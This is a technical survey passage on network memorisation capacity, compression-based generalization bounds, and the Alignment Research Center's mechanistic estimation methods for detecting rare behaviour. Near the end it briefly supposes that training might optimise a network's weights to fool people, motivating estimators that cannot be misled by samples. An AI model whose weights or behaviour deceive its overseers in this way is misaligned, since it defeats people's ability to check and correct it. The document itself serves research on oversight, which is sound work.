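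Networks can store far less than this capacity when their training data is mixed. In one experiment, filling seven-eighths of the training tokens with useless text cut the amount networks stored by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text shrank the twentyfold reduction to a twofold one. Natural text is also a mixture, so a network may store much less about rare facts than its size would allow.

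In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data without regularities. Each sequence consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 704 bits and no token helps to predict the others. They measured a network's storage as the total bits in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it with the trained network's help. For each network, they repeated this with increasingly large datasets and took the maximum.

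The networks had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters and stored a maximum of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not increase storage. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best weights.

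The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and another family of small transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts (subject, relation, object). They looked for the smallest one-layer network that could memorise every fact in a set, and tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers.

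| Study | What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 presentations each | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 100 presentations each | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, in sets of 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |

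Basareh and colleagues present their result as a departure from the earlier ones. The width of the smallest network that could store the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number, so capacity grew exponentially with width. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the network needed only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table. Every subject and object had its own entry in the table, so the table grew with the number of facts until it held 99% of all parameters. When the table is included, bits per parameter level off at about 2, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li.

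Basareh and colleagues trained networks on structured sets of facts. In some sets, every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. In others, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, networks could memorise these sets with a smaller width than random facts required. The networks had stored something shorter than the full list. The difference in width disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so whether a network stores a rule or its separate instances can depend on details of the training.

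It is harder to say how much natural knowledge would fill a network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think too little training makes such estimates less accurate. Lu and colleagues took their measurements after 50 to 200 passes over the data, but recall in their experiments kept improving for up to 1,000 passes.

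### When the data outgrows the network

Morris and colleagues trained networks on random tokens and found that each one memorised small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the network was full, and adding more sequences did not increase the total number of bits stored. On the largest datasets the total fell, probably because training ended too early. This is a suitable test of the size limit because the network stays the same while the data grows.

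If the ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to large networks, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a network of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about one bit per 520 tokens. With ten times as much text, it could store one bit per 5,200 tokens. An explanation that only had to state what the weights store would therefore become very short relative to the data.

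Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, which has regularities that a network can use on new passages. They separated these regularities from memorised passages by comparing each network with a reference network trained on much more text. They counted any bits that the first network saved on a training passage, beyond those the reference network saved, as "unintended memorization". As the training set grew, unintended memorization rose and then fell. At about the point where the data exceeded the network's capacity, performance on new text got worse and then improved rapidly. One theory is that a network with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common.

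Other measurements are consistent with this. After training on very few passages, a network could complete all of them from their first 32 tokens. With a large enough training set, it completed training passages only slightly more often than unseen ones, so its remaining successes came from general patterns.

Unintended memorization can decline without the network storing fewer facts about the world. That "Obama" follows "Barack" counts as generalization, because a reference network trained on plenty of text has also learned it. Most of the facts that an explanation has to name are of this kind, and the experiment on text does not measure how many bits of them the network stores. It does show that a full network stores fewer details of single passages and more recurring patterns.

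The facts that the network does not store are still in the data and affect its loss. Capacity measurements cannot show whether an explanation can summarise those facts or must list them.

### Compressed networks

If a network's weights compress well, the network stores less than its size suggests. Compression also matters in learning theory because it gives a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. At most 2ᴸ networks have descriptions of L bits, so when L is small compared with the amount of training data, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck alone.

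Early generalization bounds for language models treated each document as one data point. Because large networks have hundreds of times more parameters than there are training documents, researchers had to compress the networks more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens instead. It covers networks trained with the best split of a computing budget between size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter. The main term in its bound is the compressed size of the network per training token. With weights rounded to 4 bits, that is 4/20 = 0.2 bits per token, and it stays the same as networks grow because data and parameters grow in proportion.

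The resulting guarantee is loose. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, the loss on training tokens is about 2.9 bits, and the guarantee allows the loss on new tokens to be about 2.6 bits higher. But it doesn't require the extreme compression that ruined the earlier models.

Their second estimate does not depend on the number of parameters. Before training, a network contains almost no information, since its design and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. With prequential coding, which encodes each piece of data using a network trained on the pieces before it, a receiver who trains an identical copy ends up with both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same data leaves an estimate of what the network has absorbed:

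information in the network ≲ sum over tokens of (loss when first seen − loss of the finished network)

This is the area under the loss curve that also served as the simpler estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues calculated it for Pythia, an openly documented family with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and got about 600,000 · N^0.5 bits for N parameters, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. The table applies that fit to four sizes, the last two well beyond the networks measured.

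| Parameters | Training tokens | Bits at 4 per parameter | Bits from the loss curve | Loss-curve bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 4 billion | 19 billion | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 40 billion | 60 billion | 0.30 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 400 billion | 190 billion | 0.095 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 4 trillion | 600 billion | 0.03 |

For the measured networks, counting parameters gives the lower and therefore better limit. If the trend continues, the two limits cross between 20 and 30 billion parameters. Beyond that, the information in a network would grow more slowly than the network, and an explanation restricted to what the network has absorbed could shrink relative to the network's size. Increasing both parameters and tokens a hundredfold would multiply the information by about 10, or by between 6 and 16 given the uncertainty in the exponent.

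A published fit to larger language models implies about 18-fold growth, much slower than the 43- to 52-fold growth that the exponents from TinyStories and WikiText implied for the same quantity. The estimates differ because the loss falls faster with more data in the larger models, where the exponent for the effect of data is 0.37, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the two small collections. The larger models are closer to the networks that people want to explain, so their slower growth deserves more weight.

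The estimate has weaknesses as a measure of what an explanation must state. Finzi and colleagues have no compression method that produces a file of the estimated length. They also approximate one of the quantities in the subtraction, so the estimate is not a strict upper limit. Like epiplexity, it includes general methods of calculation as well as facts about the data. Because data and parameters grow together in these networks, we cannot tell from the trend which of the two limits the information. Finzi and colleagues also say they have not explained why the information is low, since a differently shaped loss curve would have given a different result.

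### Why a feature count is not a bit count

Interpretability researchers also list what a network has learned by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and a feature might respond to legal language or to a particular city. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. A larger dictionary can hold more features and usually leaves less of the activity unexplained, so the number of features depends on the researchers' choice as well as on what the network has learned.

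Features also differ in how many bits they take to state. If the network's activity at some point consists of 4,096 numbers, describing one feature at 16 bits per number takes about 65,500 bits, and describing a million features takes about 65 billion. But many features might follow from a few others. In the earlier example of 100 shapes and 100 colours, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for each of the 10,000 combinations, which would take about 655 million bits. If each combination is a shape feature added to a colour feature, it is enough to describe the 200 shape and colour features and the rule for adding them, which takes about 13 million bits.

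A larger dictionary can split one regularity into many features without revealing anything new about the data. If 50 features for dog breeds replace one feature for dogs, the feature count rises by 49. The number of extra bits needed to describe them depends on whether the breeds differ in arbitrary ways or along a few common dimensions such as size and coat. A feature active once in a billion tokens adds as much to the count as one active in every sentence, but it takes far more data before naming the rare feature saves any bits.

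Specifying which features are active on each input takes additional bits, up to about 780 for a token on which 50 out of a million features are active. Those bits describe the particular input, whereas the bits used for naming cover only the regularities that hold across inputs. A list of features also omits those regularities. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a unit that computes AND on two of them fires at a rate that depends on how often the two are active together.

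## How existing explanations handle correlated inputs

Nearly all of ARC's explanations so far concern independent inputs, so they had no input correlations to state. Hilton's circuit takes eight fair bits as input. Another heuristic explanation, which came closer than proofs did, is of a small transformer that picks the largest of k numbers, with its accuracy averaged over every possible sequence. Most of the later work uses independent Gaussian inputs, which are random numbers that follow a bell curve.

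These explanations are still useful evidence about the cost of stating input correlations. They show which correlations an estimator can deduce from the weights, and we can work out what else the estimator would need if the inputs were correlated.

| What ARC tried to explain | Inputs | What the explanation adds to the weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of random half-spaces | A random direction | Nothing | Competitive with sampling |
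| Wide networks with random weights | Independent Gaussians | Nothing | Better than sampling, except in deep networks |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | Independent Gaussians | Tensors that describe the network | Unfinished |
| A trained network with 10 parameters | Two independent Gaussians | About 40 bits of checks by hand | Nearly exact |
| A trained network with 432 parameters | Ten independent Gaussians | A partial analysis by hand | No adequate estimate |

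### Correlations inside a random network

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a series of layers that each take weighted sums of the numbers they receive and then apply an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) estimates the average output of such a network without running it. The weights are random, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

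Their method, cumulant propagation, keeps a list of summary statistics called cumulants and updates the list at every layer. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and they correct the presumption of independence:

E[XY] = κ(X) · κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

A third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that averages and covariances do not account for. All cumulants of Gaussian variables above the second order are 0, so the inputs' only nonzero cumulants are their variances, which all equal 1.

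The update for a layer's weighted sums is exact. If unit i gives input a the weight W_ia, then

Cov(z_i, z_j) = Σ_a Σ_b W_ia · W_jb · Cov(x_a, x_b)

Suppose one unit adds x₁ and x₂ and another adds x₂ and x₃. The inputs are independent, but the sums have a correlation of 0.5 because they share x₂. Applying ReLU to both sums lowers the correlation to about 0.43. The algorithm computes which hidden units are correlated from the weights, so users don't have to specify this. To track the cumulants through an activation function, it replaces the function with a polynomial that fits it well for Gaussian values. After the last layer, it returns its estimate of the average output.

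A layer of n units has roughly n^k/k! cumulants of order k, so the algorithm has to stop at some order. The Alignment Research Center gave a rule for this in 2025. The highest order d is the largest whole number for which

n^d < 1/ε²

where 1/ε² is the number of samples that the estimate has to match. For a width of 1,000 and ten million samples, d is 2, because 1,000² is a million and 1,000³ is a billion. The estimator then keeps averages and covariances and ignores nearly all correlations among three or more units. (It still needs some higher-order cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once.)

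Wu and colleagues later proved a somewhat more demanding guarantee, that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of at most a constant times 1/n^K, where n is the width. Ignoring the constant, order 2 at a width of 1,000 matches the accuracy of about a million samples, and matching ten million takes order 3.

Stopping early works because correlations in a wide random network are weak. In a network of width n, two different units typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 0.03 at a width of 1,000, and higher orders matter even less. For a network of fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². In tests at a width of 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling at order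 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test for values above 3 and gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. It estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

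This is the kind of estimate that ARC wants for dangerous behaviour, but its accuracy depends on knowing the input distribution exactly. For natural inputs, the algorithm would start with the cumulants of the data instead of a list of ones and zeros. For 1,000 inputs, a full covariance matrix has 500,500 numbers, about a tenth as many as the weights in a network of that width with four hidden layers. A full list of third-order cumulants has 167 million, about 33 times as many as the weights. If the data had no simpler description, the covariances would fit easily within ARC's limit on the length of an explanation, but the third-order cumulants would be hard to fit.

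In a random network with Gaussian inputs, Wu and colleagues can store the same third-order list in far less space, using a factorised form with around n² numbers, because all of its structure comes from the weights. The list for natural data may not factorise this way. Higher orders may not be negligible in natural data either, since much of what makes a photograph recognisable is absent from its covariances.

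Fischer and colleagues applied a version of the method to natural inputs in 2022. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer's group trained small networks on data such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the averages and covariances of each class. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the averages and full covariance matrices for ten digits come to about 3.1 million numbers. Stating these as precisely as 60,000 training images allow takes roughly 19 million bits. But the choice among ten labels carries only 3.3 bits per image, or about 200,000 bits over the whole training set. To explain which digit the network reports, the full matrices would take more bits to state than the labels carry until there were about nine million images.

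That calculation shows that a list of input statistics can be useful for estimation and still be far too long by the standard of surprise accounting. This does not count against the training method, which only has to work. The calculation also assumes that nobody has a shorter description of the covariances, but a few numbers might capture how neighbouring pixels vary together.

### The estimation challenge

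Depth remains a problem even without input correlations. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of hidden layers L, making the bound a constant times (L/n)^K. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which contestants try to better estimate the average output of random networks on Gaussian inputs. They may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects that the best possible methods will not.

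AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks in that phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, so L/n was 1/8. By the conjecture, each further order of cumulants would then reduce the error only about eightfold, ignoring constants. The second phase, which accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, for which the reduction would be about 64-fold.

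A better method for deep networks would make ARC's larger plan more plausible. But it would provide little evidence about how much description input correlations require, because contestants know the whole input distribution in advance and can state it in one line.

### Half-spaces with uneven directions

A simpler problem is closer to the case of correlated inputs. The task is to estimate the probability that a random direction x has a nonnegative dot product with each of k unit vectors. This probability is the volume of an intersection of half-spaces. It is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer ReLU network are active.

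If the k conditions were independent, the probability of satisfying all of them would be 1/2^k. For two vectors at right angles, this gives the correct value of 1/4. If the angle is 60 degrees, the probability is 1/3, because a direction that satisfies one condition is more likely to satisfy the other.

The Alignment Research Center solves the problem for vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. Its algorithm takes the vectors one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the function that is 1 where every condition so far holds and 0 elsewhere. The degree of the polynomial is the largest d for which n^d is at most 1/ε², which is almost the same rule as for the order of the cumulants.

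ARC also believes that, apart from some details, it has solved one uneven case, in which the vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, a and b are numbers, and the vectors have the same spread in every direction except along μ. In 2025, ARC had no solution for an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a 2026 update, extends the approach to random logic formulas and to permanents, which are sums of products of matrix entries. It reports success mainly where the functions and distributions have enough symmetry, and gives no solution for general Σ.

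Here Σ describes how the vectors vary, and the inputs are still uncorrelated. But a line of algebra connects the two. If a matrix A turns uncorrelated Gaussian inputs x into correlated inputs Ax, then

v · (Ax) = (Aᵀv) · x

Correlated inputs with evenly distributed vectors give the same probabilities as uncorrelated inputs with unevenly distributed vectors, so the open problem includes correlated Gaussian inputs. The solved case hardly helps with them, because when the vectors average to zero, its covariance reduces to aI, which has no correlations.

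In the open problem, the estimator may know Σ exactly, so the difficulty does not come from naming cost. An explanation could state all the input covariances and still lack an efficient way to use them. All three answers about how naming cost scales leave that possibility open.

### Trained networks

Training creates correlations that a random network would be very unlikely to have. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that specific higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and proposes using advice to identify which ones to track. ARC had earlier suggested a version that needs less computation, in which advice picks out particular covariances when there is too little time to compute them all. Either kind of advice would in effect list correlations, and specifying one triple from 1,000 units would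 take about 27 bits. Advice could also list correlations among inputs, but ARC has not tried this.

In its first serious attempt at a trained network, ARC considers a network with a very wide hidden layer of random weights, followed by a second layer that training adjusts. The inputs are again independent Gaussians. Cumulant propagation can fail here because the trained weights may make high-order cumulants the largest. The new method treats the network's output, before its last activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of the degree-d terms form a tensor, an array with d indices, and the estimator receives these tensors as advice.

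Suppose the network has 100 inputs and two million hidden units. The tensors up to degree 3 contain about 177,000 different numbers, well below the two million trained weights. Degree 4 would add 4.4 million. ARC says the tensors it needs fit in the advice as long as there are fewer samples to match than hidden units.

The estimator must then sum an infinite series of combinations of the tensors. ARC can do this by brute force when the hidden layer is far larger than the input, and has made partial progress on other cases. The tensors describe the network's calculation, so none of the advice describes the data. If the inputs were correlated Gaussians, every combination would also involve their covariances, and non-Gaussian inputs would add higher-order cumulants. ARC lists other input distributions as a possible next direction.

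ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, provides the only figure in bits for a trained network. One of the networks has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. Its task is to report the position of the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two. It fails on about one pair in 13,000.

The explanation takes around 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. The network's output is a different linear function of the inputs in each of several wedge-shaped regions, and comparing coefficients in four of them takes 4 more bits. In two other regions the coefficients match to within about one part in 2¹¹, which accounts for the remaining 22 bits. These facts imply that the network makes mistakes only in a thin wedge beside the line x₀ = x₁. Independent Gaussian inputs are equally likely to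 fall in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle that the wedge covers.

Correlated inputs would change that last step. If x₀ and x₁ had a correlation of 0.95, they would be close together more often, and the share of pairs in the wedge would rise by a factor of √(1.95/0.05), or about 6.2. The network would then fail about once in 2,100 pairs. The 40 bits about the weights would stay the same, and the explanation would need only one more number, the correlation. For pairs that do not follow a bell curve, the correlation might not be enough, since the error rate depends on how often the two numbers are nearly equal.

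ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For a network that learned from text, some of those bits went into learning the text. The standard would therefore allow bits for stating correlations that the network has learned, but few for correlations that affect its behaviour without having shaped its weights.

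Even with independent inputs, ARC understands only very small networks. It believes it more or less understands one with 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified several hidden units in it that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out, but they could not use this to estimate accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. Most of the other units have dense connections, and the errors from approximating them add up.

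ARC had earlier tried a more ambitious target. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) was about outputs too rare to find by running a model on random inputs. Hilton later said in a talk that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling, and that the team had since moved to simpler networks with random weights. That comparison measured the accuracy of the estimates and did not count the bits needed to describe a language model's inputs.

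### Fitting a distribution to real data

A program can define the inputs for some real tasks. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. The rules of the game or simulation can replace a list of correlations, as a generator would. Wu and colleagues describe inputs known only through examples as a separate key challenge.

ARC plans to fit a distribution to samples of the inputs and then deduce the network's behaviour from the fitted distribution. The estimator is not allowed to conclude that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. It has to derive the correlation from the weights, because training may have optimised them to fool people, which is not a concern with data from nature.

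ARC's simplest example is the earlier one, where a single input comes from a bell curve with an unknown mean. With T samples, one can either average the network's outputs or fit the mean and calculate from it. The squared error falls as 1/T with both methods, but fitting has a smaller constant.

The advantage of fitting over averaging depends on the network. Let the variance be 1. If the network outputs x, the two methods are equally good. If it outputs x² and the true mean is 1, averaging has a squared error of about 6/T and fitting has about 4/T. For the earlier network that fails when x exceeds 4, fitting's squared error is about 1,800 times smaller. Averaging's error comes from all the variation in the outputs, while fitting's comes only from uncertainty about the mean. Stating a mean estimated from a million samples takes only about 10 bits.

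These gains require the right family of distributions. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from some unusual source and always exceeds 4, while the rest follow a bell curve with mean 0. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 7,600. The fitted bell curve gives about 1 in 32,000, and more data will not correct the error. Averaging the network's outputs on a million sampled inputs would usually come within 10% of the true rate. Real inputs already contain their correlations, so sampling them doesn't require stating those correlations.

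To fit anything more complicated, ARC expects to need a prior, an initial assumption about which distributions are likely. One suggestion is a Gaussian whose covariance matrix follows a power law. For 1,000 inputs, the power law could summarise the 1,000 variances along the matrix's main directions in a few numbers, but it would not determine the directions, which take another 499,500 numbers. The prior was supposed to help with the question of whether natural data needs all of those numbers, and ARC gives no estimate.

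The other suggestion is to treat the inputs as Gaussian noise passed through a generative model of a given depth. Nobody knows how large this model would have to be, which is also true of the generator that ARC suggested building into the network. Researchers have measured storage of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter in small networks. At that rate, a generator with a billion weights could store 2 to 3.6 billion bits about its data, and those bits would count toward the total needed to state the input correlations.

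The plan also requires extra computation, but does not include an estimate of how much. Once ARC has fitted a generator, its estimator must deduce the generator's outputs before it can deduce what the network does with them. The prior assumes that the generator's weights are random, which is the case that cumulant propagation can handle. Fitting them to text would make the generator a trained network, and would bring back the problem of finding which high-order correlations matter. In its June 2026 overview, ARC describes the work on real data as having recently become "a series of bounded technical questions", but it has not yet worked on them.
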